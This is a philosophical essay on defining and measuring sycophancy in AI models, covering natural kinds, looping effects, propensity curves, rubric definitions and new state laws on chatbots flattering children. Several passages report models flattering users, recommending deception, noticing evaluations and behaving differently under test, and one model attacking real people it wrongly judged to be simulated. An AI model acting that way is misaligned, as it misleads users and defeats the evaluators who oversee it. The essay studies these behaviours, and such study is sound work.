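The polio virus is only part of why any particular patient falls ill, as Putnam accepted. He said the disease's name picks out a "suitably invariant part" of the cause. Doctors had little trouble deciding which part that was, presumably because they already knew a good deal about infections and what they were looking for.

Sycophancy has too many candidate causes. Swapping in the accuracy prompt removed most of Gemini's failures, so the system prompt is clearly a large part of the cause, but hardly anyone would say that "sycophancy" names a system prompt. It could instead name something the network learned, the training rewards that taught it, or the company's wish to keep its users happy. Putnam's later philosophy suggests that "the same" always means the same in some respect. Ice and liquid water are the same substance, though they differ in other ways. McDowell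 argues that once Putnam lets kinds depend on people's interests, he can no longer support his own verdict about Twin Earth. This dependence on interests is also awkward for a realist about sycophancy, who wanted facts about the models to settle what the word refers to, regardless of anyone's purposes.

People called each other sycophants long before language models existed, so the first samples of sycophancy were human flatterers. A language model may well lack whatever drove them, perhaps the hope of favours from someone powerful. If so, by the reasoning of Twin Earth, the model's behaviour would not be sycophancy even if it looked exactly like it.

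The best answer is probably that AI researchers gave the old word a new use, as a name for whatever causes certain behaviour in models. But then they need to agree roughly on which behaviours count as examples. People who cannot tell gold from brass can rely on experts who can, but Ye and colleagues found that one researcher's ratings of sycophantic behaviours were a poor guide to another's.

The samples may also have more than one cause. Kripke said that if about half of the original samples of gold had been one substance and half another, people might have concluded that there were two kinds of gold, or dropped the word. Evaluators could do either with sycophancy. If caving in and unearned praise turn out to have separate causes, it would make sense to report two scores instead of their sum.

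Researchers can also revise the samples as they go. Cronbach and Meehl describe someone who builds an intelligence test from seven tasks and finds that only four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, correlate with one another. The tester has to drop the other three, one of which is reaction time. The remaining four suggest that intelligence is skill with words, until the tester finds that a block puzzle with mimed instructions also correlates with them. The tester's idea of intelligence changes twice, each time because of a result that no definition could have settled.

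If each behaviour has its own mix of causes, with none common to them all, then no rubric is a valid measure of sycophancy by the criterion of Borsboom and colleagues, however consistent its scores are. The counts would still be useful to users such as the hospital worried about wrong medical answers.

### Traits that developers train against

Ian Hacking drew attention to kinds that change when people classify them, whereas a virus doesn't behave differently because doctors have diagnosed it correctly. *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* contrasts multiple personality disorder with quarks, which don't change when physicists classify them. Patients diagnosed with the disorder often come to behave more like others with that diagnosis, which reinforces it. Hacking called this a looping effect.

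A similar loop could easily form around sycophancy in AI. Researchers publish a rubric, developers train new models to do well on it, those models show fewer of the listed behaviours, and researchers rewrite the rubric to catch what remains. This loop doesn't require the models to know how people classify them, and Allen discusses two others like it in *Kinds behaving badly*. Breeders select dogs to fit the standard for a breed, and may broaden the standard if inbreeding leaves the dogs disabled. When doctors identify a bacterium as harmful, people try to wipe it out, the mutants that survive treatment spread, and the classification grows to include the new strains. The bacterial case is the more worrying comparison because it suggests that the sycophancy most likely to survive training is the sort that current rubrics miss.

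Rachel Cooper objects that Hacking hasn't shown that a label changes how people behave, since they might have behaved the same way without it. This objection has little force when a developer trains a model against a sycophancy score, because without the label there would be no score to train against.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI belongs to a kind that responds to being classified, as people do, or to one that doesn't, like quarks. Fellows (2023), in *Making Up a Mimic*, argues that AI tools belong to kinds that do not respond to classification, though people have designed them to seem as if they do. Allen accepts that there are feedback loops between bacteria or dog breeds and the way people classify them, but thinks that human kinds have extra loops, because people can be mistaken about which kind they belong to and can fake its characteristics. She leaves open whether only humans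 can have these extra loops. A model that recognised a sycophancy test and behaved better only while taking it would be a hard case for both views.

Sycophancy may still have an underlying cause. Looping arguably makes human kinds unstable, but Vesterinen (2022) notes in *Identifying the Explanatory Domain of the Looping Effect* that realists reply that the same is true of some typical natural kinds. Bacteria that evolve resistance are still bacteria, and they still make people ill. Looping is a bigger problem for the rubric, because behaviours that were good signs of the cause may stop being signs of it.

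Putnam's essay contains an extreme version of this problem. He imagined "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to wince or scream and who mention their pain only in pleasant voices. Their remote descendants pretend not to know what pain is. Putnam thought it clear that all of them would feel pain, and that it would therefore be wrong to define pain by behaviour. Training could likewise remove every flattering phrase that a rubric lists, whether or not it also removed whatever produced the flattery. The model would get the same excellent score in either case.

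### Evidence for a common cause

Sühr and colleagues write the usual model of a single hidden trait as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the score on item i, ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the item depends on the trait, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. If the noise in each item is independent of the trait and of the noise in the others, the items correlate only because they share the trait. When all the scores and the trait are on a standard scale, the correlation between two items is simply the product of their λs.

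Researchers can test this. Suppose that four behaviours depend on one trait, with λs of 0.8 for caving in, 0.7 for unearned praise, 0.5 for withheld criticism and 0.6 for echoing the user's opinions. Across many models, caving in and praise should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and withheld criticism and echoing at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The product of these two correlations is 0.168, and the other two ways of pairing the behaviours give the same product (0.40 × 0.42 and 0.48 × 0.35). But if caving in and praise shared one cause, and withheld criticism and echoing shared another, unrelated cause, the first product would be well above zero and the other two would be about zero.

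Real scores would fit the pattern only roughly. Testing it would require far more than the eight models in *FIGS*, preferably from many developers, since models from one company tend to share their training. Even a good fit would not identify the trait, which might be general friendliness or a tendency to write long replies, so evaluators would also need discriminant evidence.

Experiments can give stronger evidence of a shared cause than correlations can. Cronbach and Meehl credit the psychologist Gulliksen with the point that if coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their thinking in school, that counts in favour of the test, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. A developer could run the same check on an AI model by training it only to stop caving in, then using other rubrics and new prompts to see whether unearned praise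 and withheld criticism have fallen too. If they have, the behaviours probably share a cause. If only caving in has fallen, either it has its own cause or the training has suppressed one symptom. The developer would also have to check that the model still accepts sound corrections, because a model that had become stubborn and curt would also score well on all three rubrics.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, telling models to flatter raised all three facets together. This does not show that the facets share a cause when models have not been told to flatter, because the instruction caused all three to rise. A person told to act ill might cough, limp and complain of a headache, but this would not show that the three symptoms have one cause in real patients.

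Researchers can also look for a common cause inside the model, and a thought experiment in Putnam's essay helps show what would count as good evidence. Putnam imagined scientists examining the brains of people who deny all knowledge of pain. In ordinary people, a certain spike of electrical activity accompanies pain, but finding that spike in these brains would prove little, because almost anything could cause it. Brain waves that a simple code turned into coherent English sentences about pain would be far better evidence, because chance could not plausibly produce them. Similarly, an internal signal that merely accompanies flattering replies is weak evidence of a common cause. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers found a signal by studying how a model gives in to pressure, turned that signal down, and saw the unearned praise disappear as well.

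## The view that the construct is a disposition to respond to incentives

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure the tendencies of AI systems the way a glassmaker can measure the fragility of a wine glass. The glassmaker strikes identical glasses harder and harder and notes the force at which they break, without needing to know how their atoms bond. Evaluators, similarly, may not need to find a cause inside the model. Fragility is a disposition, a property that consists in what would happen under certain conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough, even if nobody ever does. Likewise, a model could be sycophantic before it had flattered anyone.

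Voudouris and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of disposition. Capabilities vary with the demands of a task, so a model that can multiply three-digit numbers may fail with ten-digit ones. Propensities vary with incentives, which are features of a situation that make a system more or less inclined to do something it can do. Their examples of incentives include a user who would seem frustrated by a refusal, a moral justification for a harmful request, and signs that somebody is monitoring the conversation. Sycophancy and honesty are propensities on this account.

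This view uses three conditions from earlier philosophical work on dispositions. First, a disposition has a causal basis. When a glass breaks, for example, something about the glass, together with the force of the blow, makes it break. Second, dispositions come in degrees. Third, people can compare dispositions, such as the fragility of two glasses, without testing them under identical conditions. The third condition matters most for comparing laboratories. To meet the causal condition, experimenters have to show that changing the context changes the behaviour, but they don't have to identify the mechanism. A model could therefore have a measurable propensity for sycophancy whether or not caving in and flattery form a property cluster with a common cause.

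### A curve instead of a score

Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as

p(v | π, θ)

where p is a probability and v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving up a correct answer. The vertical bar means "given". The letter π has nothing to do with circles here. It stands for measured features of the context, such as how many times the user has insisted, and θ stands for whatever properties of the system affect the outcome. An evaluator holds θ fixed by testing the same system throughout, varies π, and counts how often v happens at each value. With one feature the result is a curve, and with two or more it is a surface.

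To hold θ fixed, evaluators have to decide what counts as the system. If it is the bare model, the accuracy prompt that cut Gemini's sycophancy score changed the context, but if it is the product that people use, the prompt created a different system. Voudouris and colleagues think either choice can be right as long as evaluators state it. They compare a model behind safety filters to a glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, and evaluators have to say whether the score describes the glass alone or the glass and box together.

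An ordinary benchmark score compresses the curve into one number:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the height of the curve at one level of π, and each w is the share of prompts at that level. The weights therefore depend on which prompts the benchmark's makers happened to write or select. *FIGS*, for instance, gives more weight to difficult scenarios.

Voudouris and colleagues give the example of someone with no theory of heat who tests a cup of tea with eight indicators, including some marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight react, so the tester reports a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the score depends on which indicators the tester happened to have.

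Voudouris and colleagues sketch an example for honesty, but they ran no models and report no results. In their example, the evaluator would vary how strongly the user justifies a request on moral grounds, how urgent or vulnerable the user's situation seems, and whether there are signs of oversight, then record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of roughly this kind on several sizes of the open models Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, and on Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the model must choose between correcting the manager and accepting the praise. Telling the truth costs the user a raise, which the experimenters varied from $1,000 to $100,000. When models had to answer at once, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and the probability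 of honesty tended to fall as the cost rose. That probability was usually higher when the models reasoned first.

That is a real response to a graded incentive, with the amounts fixed in advance. But the model is giving advice, and the user would lose the money. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether models recommend deception, which may differ from what the models would do themselves under pressure. They also found that models tended to favour whichever option came last, so an evaluator who always listed the honest option last would get a curve that overstated the models' honesty.

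### Two models whose curves cross

In an invented example, two models answer factual questions correctly, and a user then objects between one and five times without giving a reason. The evaluator runs both models many times for each number of objections and counts how often each model gives up the correct answer.

| Times the user objects | Model A gives in | Model B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
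| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 35% | 45% |
| 5 | 40% | 65% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |

Models A and B would tie on a benchmark with equal numbers of prompts at each level. Suppose one laboratory writes mostly gentle prompts, with 40% at the first level, 30% at the second, 20% at the third and 10% at the fourth. Model A scores 25% and model B 14.5%. Another laboratory writes mostly prompts with stubborn users and reverses the mix, with 40% at the fifth level and none at the first. Model A then scores 35% and model B 45.5%. The laboratories would disagree about which model is more sycophantic, although both used the same rubric and neither made an error.

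*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of pressure on models that interpret medical images. Across the models, sycophancy under appeals to authority correlated at −0.51 with sycophancy under mimicry, which puts no open social pressure on the model. Models that resisted one tended to give in to the other, so a benchmark's mix of the two would affect its ranking. For some other pairs of pressures, the correlation was positive and as high as 0.80, so their mix would matter much less.

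### Reading scores against a shared scale

The main practical attraction of the dispositional view is that scores are comparable when evaluators read them against the same measured feature of the context, even if the prompts differ. Two laboratories that published curves for models A and B would therefore have had nothing to disagree about. One laboratory could ask about medicine and another about history, just as two engineers can use different hammers if both report the force in newtons. They would still have to check that the subject has no effect of its own, or else measure it as another part of π.

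This view also better describes the two laboratories that both reported 20% with the any-change rubric. If they had varied insistence and evidence separately, the curve for laboratory A's model would presumably have risen with insistence and the curve for laboratory B's with evidence.

Curves do not always produce a ranking, though. Voudouris and colleagues suggest comparing either whole response surfaces or the value of π at which the probability crosses a critical threshold. Model A reaches 20% after one objection and 40% after five, while model B reaches 20% after three and 40% after four, so which model looks worse depends on the threshold. Model A is more sycophantic under light pressure and model B under heavy pressure, and I don't think there is a further fact about which is more sycophantic overall.

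*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with Voudouris and colleagues, comes closest to a working version of this programme. In one of its examples, a system that prefers red objects has to pick whichever pot holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference does. The more extra money it takes to make the system choose the blue pot, the stronger its preference for red.

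They place each propensity on a scale from −3 to +3 and give every test item a band, from l to u, within which a system should succeed. Apart from a scaling factor, the probability of success is

σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how steep it is, and θ is now the system's position on the scale. The first factor shrinks when θ is below the band and the second when it is above, so too little of a propensity and too much both cause failure. That suits sycophancy, where a model can also go wrong by refusing to accept a sound correction.

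Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used easy questions, so that failures would reflect propensity more than lack of ability. They told a dozen models to lean one way or the other, by set amounts, on colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured propensity closely tracked the instructed level, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Adding the propensity bands to difficulty ratings also slightly improved predictions of which questions models would get right on benchmarks left out of the training data, by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study did not test sycophancy, so whether the method works for it is still open.

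### Rubrics on both sides of the formula

Someone still has to decide which responses count as v. The right-to-wrong rubric and the unearned-praise rubric would produce different curves for the same model, and nothing in the formula favours either. Voudouris and colleagues take the target behaviour as given, which causes a problem in their honesty sketch. It tracks whether the model provides "disallowed procedural advice", but a model could give such advice truthfully. The curve would therefore describe compliance with forbidden requests rather than honesty, however carefully the evaluator varied the incentives.

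Building the incentive into the definition still leaves a choice. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines levels of pressure in advance, from none at level 0 to increasingly strong assertions of authority at levels 1 to 3. It counts a model as sycophantic if pressure changes its answers or if its answers don't follow the evidence supplied. A model that ignores both the authority and the evidence therefore counts as sycophantic, although most people would call it stubborn. The paper presents the definition as a working framework, which seems appropriate.

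Rubrics are also needed to score the context. Objections can be counted, but someone has to judge how urgent a plea sounds or how good a moral excuse is. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, wrote rubrics for 28 propensities, none of them sycophancy, honesty or deception. One AI model wrote test items for particular bands on the scale, and another used the same rubrics to rate the items without seeing the intended bands. The rated band matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of items, and both its ends were within one level for 83.2%. This agreement is decent, but Romero and colleagues point out that it shows only internal consistency, because there is no ground truth about the right band.

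### Which features of the context matter

Pressure, the obvious thing to vary when testing for sycophancy, may not be a single quantity. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text, and found that a bare statement of the wrong answer produced more sycophancy (57.9% on average) than an appeal to authority (45.1%) or to what other people think (39.8%). Most people would probably have expected the bare statement to be the weakest of the three. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), flattery and claims of status were the strongest triggers, while recasting the matter in moral terms consistently reduced sycophancy.

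Results from tests of deception conflict too. *DecepEval* (2026), using tasks with software tools, found that incentives raised deception the most in eight of nine models and that pressure raised it the least in seven. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, found the opposite order, with active deception rising from 49.9% with a neutral prompt to 55.6% with a reward and 68.5% with pressure. For one model, GLM-5.2, the reward lowered it from 62.5% to 49.2%. "Pressure" may mean different things in the two benchmarks, but in that case their results cannot be placed on the same scale.

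Voudouris and colleagues concede that no mature theory identifies the relevant features. They argue that finding these features is the central scientific task, and that early thermometer makers progressed despite wrong theories of heat because they stated their assumptions and could revise them. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but it gives little help to someone comparing two published scores today.

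They do insist that evaluators define and measure π before testing and independently of the results. If evaluators instead labelled prompts "high pressure" because models gave in to them, the curve would rise by construction, and adding new models to the test could change the labels. The surprising result for bare statements was informative only because the researchers had not defined strength by its effect.

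### When the model recognises the test

AI models increasingly recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do, unlike a glass, which breaks the same way inside a laboratory as outside it. Voudouris and colleagues include signs of oversight among the features to vary, but they do not discuss what happens if the whole experiment is itself a sign of oversight.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, though one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that success in a test of whether models respect warnings was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use. The models mentioned being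 tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

A model's guess about the test's aim seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was to resist malicious instructions planted in the task, which would make a warning look like a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told models that they were in an evaluation, it made no significant difference. Telling them the right aim raised success substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it substantially. The tests matched real cases only approximately, but the effect of stating the aim makes it unlikely that the models' guesses were merely a side effect.

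A proponent of the dispositional view would naturally respond by adding test recognition to π and varying it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on a small scale with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model took fewer shortcuts either way, but the line doubled its lead from 23 points to 46. The study took a couple of days and covered only one environment. The line also hinted at the test's aim as well as its existence, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain announcement did not.

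A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to control than the number of objections, because it depends on the model as well as the prompt. One model can treat a prompt as a conversation while another treats the same prompt as a test, so two laboratories could match every measured feature of the context and still be comparing different situations. Recognition could also distort the curve that relates caving in to the number of objections. A user who objects five times without giving a reason is rather contrived, so a model that stops caving in at that level may have become firmer or may have recognised the test.

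Evaluators cannot rely on models to mention that they recognise a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 could identify tests 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has used readings of a model's internal activity instead. For Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often.

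Refusing to draw any conclusion is probably too strict. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. If real users set the same odd task, the model will probably be suspicious then too, so the test still represents real use. Fixed tests also need not be the only evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using them alongside adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment.

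Bad behaviour in a suspected test also remains evidence, because a model that can convince itself that a real situation is a test may behave there as it does in tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

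## The view that the rubric answers to a definition chosen for a purpose

Evaluators who plot how sycophancy changes with pressure still have to decide which responses count as sycophantic. The fourth view is that they should choose a definition that suits their purpose, and that a good rubric applies it accurately.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI using a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition that someone selects or writes from that range. The *measurement instrument* is everything that puts the definition into practice, such as the rubric, the judge and the rule for combining results. The last level is the scores.

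### From the word to the score

Suppose a hospital wants to test whether a chatbot that answers patients' questions is sycophantic. The background concept covers everything researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean, but the hospital mainly worries that patients will talk the chatbot out of correct medical advice. So it defines sycophancy as giving up a correct answer after a patient objects without offering new evidence.

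For Wallach and colleagues, that definition is unfinished until the hospital also lists the observable things that matter, which they call indicators, and states how these combine into a score. Here the indicators are whether the first answer was correct, whether the patient offered evidence, and whether the chatbot ended with a wrong answer. The score is the share of conversations that ended with a wrong answer, among those where the first answer was correct and the patient objected without evidence. If the chatbot behaves like the model in the invented example, and none of the users in that example offered evidence, it gives up 12 of 80 correct answers and scores 15%. This score suits the hospital better than the right-to-wrong rubric's 12%, because the hospital wants to know how often patients can argue the chatbot out of sound advice.

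The hospital builds an instrument only after it has chosen a definition. It decides whether doctors or an AI model should judge the answers, writes instructions with examples and counterexamples, and tries them on a few transcripts. The trial may show that the definition needs revising. For example, a patient might object that her sister, who is a nurse, disagrees. That is arguably some evidence, and the hospital has to decide whether it counts under the definition. Wallach and colleagues expect this kind of revision.

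Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their worked example. They define it through linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, then count each pattern in an output and add up the counts. Adding the counts is also part of the definition, and it treats comparing a group to a disease as no worse than comparing it to an inanimate object. Members of the groups might well dispute that, and they could do so without knowing anything about machine learning. Wallach and colleagues see this as a major advantage of keeping the definition separate from the instrument.

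### Disputes about the definition and about the instrument

Some benchmarks count sympathy towards an upset user as sycophancy, and *FIGS* doesn't. Their definitions differ, so a better judge would not settle the disagreement. By contrast, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave different verdicts on the same answers under the same instructions. That difference came from the judges, and one of them was presumably wrong about each exchange on which they differed.

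Whether the any-change rubric measures sycophancy well depends on how the laboratory defines the term. If sycophancy means any retreat under pushback, the rubric applies the definition faithfully, and critics should argue with the definition. If it means yielding to mere insistence, the rubric measures it badly because it also counts justified corrections. Excluding those corrections would have reduced laboratory B's figure from 20% to no more than 2%.

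Vague definitions make it harder to tell a judge's mistake from a difference in definition. Two judges who disagree about "unearned praise" may have different definitions in mind, without either making a mistake. Listing indicators reduces this problem but can't remove it, because people have to interpret the indicators too.

Many evaluators seem to skip the definition. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024), observes that AI researchers appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, roughly 97 had no definition, 166 had a contested one (47.8% of the stated definitions), and 182 (41% of all the benchmarks) had a widely agreed one.

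These figures are only a rough guide to today's behavioural tests, because the papers date from 2018 to 2024 and mostly concern capabilities. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper also agreed only moderately. Behavioural tests may well do worse, since Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks for alignment, meaning whether models behave as people want, often try to measure contested concepts such as harmlessness. Even without a consensus, they recommend that researchers state the definition they chose, name what it leaves out, and score each part of a composite concept separately.

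### Why there may be several good definitions

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that some words resist a single definition because the cases they cover resemble one another in various ways but share no single feature. She calls the concepts behind these words *Ballung* concepts, from a German word for a cluster or congestion that Otto Neurath had used. Poverty is an example. A government can count the people whose income is below 60% of the median, or the people who cannot afford a fixed basket of goods. If everyone's income doubled while prices stayed the same, the first count would not change and the second would fall. The first suits someone worried about exclusion from ordinary life, and the second suits someone worried about hunger, but each leaves out some of what people mean by poverty.

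Sycophancy could be a Ballung concept even if caving in and unearned praise have nothing in common inside the model. Boyd's property clusters, by contrast, need a mechanism that holds the properties together.

Rudolf Carnap called replacing a loose concept with an exact one *explication*, and in 1950 he proposed four standards for it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, and it should be exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and as simple as the other standards allow. One of his examples is the everyday concept of a fish, which once covered anything that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales. People who had called whales fish were not wrong about whales, but the narrower concept let zoologists say far more that was true of all fish.

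By these standards, the hibiscus rubric is exact and simple but fails on similarity and fruitfulness. The hospital's definition does much better. It is fairly exact, and it covers the behaviour that researchers surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated most sycophantic.

P. F. Strawson objected that explication, which replaces an everyday concept with a more exact one, changes the subject. Someone who wishes they understood the human heart, he remarked, does not want a physiology textbook. A parent who asks whether a chatbot will flatter their child might feel similarly if told what percentage of medical answers the chatbot abandoned. Strawson's objection is fair against anyone who publishes a "sycophancy score" without defining it. It is weaker when the definition appears beside the score, because the parent can then see that the score was designed to answer a different question.

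Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, extends the point about purposes to kinds in general. On this account, the right boundary for a kind is the one that best serves people's aims in using it, which can be ethical or political as well as scientific. Brigandt also doubts that any one theory of kinds fits every science. Matthew Slater's theory, for instance, requires only that a cluster of properties be stable, for whatever reason. Brigandt finds this plausible for some psychiatric disorders, whose causes are unknown or disputed, but thinks it leaves out something essential when scientists need a kind for causal explanations.

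A single sycophancy score is useful to a parent choosing a chatbot if models that flatter children about homework also reliably flatter them about friendships, whatever the reason. A developer who wants to train the behaviour away needs to know whether both kinds of flattery have the same cause. The causal view could therefore be right for the developer's definition of sycophancy but unnecessary for the parent's.

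### Taking the word away

In 2011 David Chalmers proposed testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still find something to disagree about that was part of their original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. Another way to run the test is to give each party's meaning of the word its own subscript. Chalmers borrowed an example from William James, in which campers argue about whether a man who circles a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. The campers agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment and differ only over the words "go round".

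Two evaluators might disagree about whether the model in the invented example is very sycophantic because one is thinking of how often it gave up a correct answer (12% of conversations) and the other of how often it gave unearned praise (30%). Both accept the two figures, so unless they also disagree about how much each behaviour matters, they disagree only about which behaviour to call sycophancy.

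The dispute about sympathy, by contrast, may remain even when both sides stop using the word "sycophancy". They can agree that a model told an upset user it was sorry and then disagreed with the user. One side may still believe that the sympathy made the user less likely to take the criticism seriously, which is a factual claim that an experiment could test. Or they may agree on all the facts and differ over whether developers ought to discourage such replies. Chalmers thinks that some concepts are so basic that nobody can restate a dispute about them in simpler terms, and "ought" may be one of them. In that case the test has revealed a real disagreement about values.

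A dispute about what a word means can still have practical consequences, because people attach rewards and penalties to words. A company that is fined for sycophancy, for example, will care a lot about which behaviours the word covers.

### Two laws on flattering children

California and New York have both passed laws that restrict how chatbots may flatter children. California's legislators at first defined sycophancy partly by its effect on the user. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for a 1 July hearing, gives that earlier wording. A response was sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of "optimizing engagement", or roughly, keeping the person on the app. It was *excessively* sycophantic if it was likely to have a "substantial effect of subverting or impairing the user's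 autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Companies would have had to prevent only excessively sycophantic responses.

That last phrase closely matches California's legal definition of a dark pattern, an interface that manipulates people. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general had told AI companies that sycophantic outputs are dark patterns. The definition had a clear purpose, and it was fruitful in the sense that it connected a new concept to established law. Designing a test for it would have been much harder.

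This definition concerns what happens to the user, so a judge could not apply it by reading transcripts alone. Evaluators would need an experiment in which some people talk to the chatbot and others talk to a version that doesn't validate them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, and more convinced that they were right.

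That is an effect on people's decisions, but good advice affects decisions too. To show that flattery had impaired anyone's autonomy, experimenters would need to define autonomy, for example as users' ability to name the best reason against their own plan. People would then argue about that definition instead of the definition of sycophancy. The bill also concerned children, and few people would want to run such a trial on them. Evaluators could run it on adults, find out which features of a reply predict the effect, and write a rubric for those features, but they could not be sure that the rubric worked for children.

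The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September omits the definition and does not mention sycophancy, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, companies whose chatbots are open to children must take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". A judge can apply that standard to a transcript. In the invented example, the 12 abandoned answers would be irrelevant, while the 30 conversations with unearned praise could count, though mild praise might not be excessive. A chatbot that gave in to a child who insisted that 7 × 8 is 54 would not fall under this clause unless it also praised the child excessively.

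Even an accurate praise rubric would not show whether a company had complied, because the law sets no maximum rate of praise and requires only reasonable measures. The natural evidence would be a comparison of praise rates with and without those measures. Companies must also summarise their evaluations of "covered harms", such as severe emotional harm, and cite the public benchmarks they consulted. But excessive praise is not itself a covered harm, so a company could probably comply without publishing a flattery score.

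New York's legislators broadened their rule as they revised it. The first version of the Senate bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), covered outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety", so a judge would have had to find a conflict between the flattery and the child's safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a later version on 28 October, as Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In this version, the Senate dropped the safety test. The law now covers outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" and defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. An amended version of A10379, the matching Assembly bill, doesn't define them either, as the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows.

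In terms of the four levels, New York has written a background concept into law. If unearned praise and abandoned correct answers both count, between 30 and 42 of the 100 invented conversations contain prohibited outputs. The law also applies to design features that produce such outputs "at any point" in an interaction, so the share of flattering replies would be a poor guide to a company's legal risk. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being flattering, a conversation with 20 replies has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing at least one flattering reply. A company might argue that an occasional flattering reply isn't a design feature, and a court would have to decide.

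Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague, as Atkins (2026) reports in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*. New York's attorney general may write rules to enforce the law and could include a definition in them. Without one, companies risk penalties of up to $25,000 per violation over a word that researchers use in different ways.

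### Who chooses, and how the choice can go wrong

If definitions depend on purposes, someone has to decide whose purposes count. Wallach and colleagues want policymakers, users and marginalised communities to take part alongside developers. Brigandt likewise argues that scientists' values need not decide the matter, and that psychiatric categories, for example, may have to reflect the values of the people who receive the diagnoses. Brigandt also notes that the boundary of a single kind can fall in different places depending on the aim, so consulting more people may produce more definitions.

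Many users like sycophancy, which makes it harder to decide who should define it. According to the California committee, the Stanford study also found that people come to trust sycophantic AI more and want to use it more. If users wrote the definition, they might exempt the flattery that misleads them. Doctors or parents would probably write a stricter one, but it isn't obvious that they should decide for other adults.

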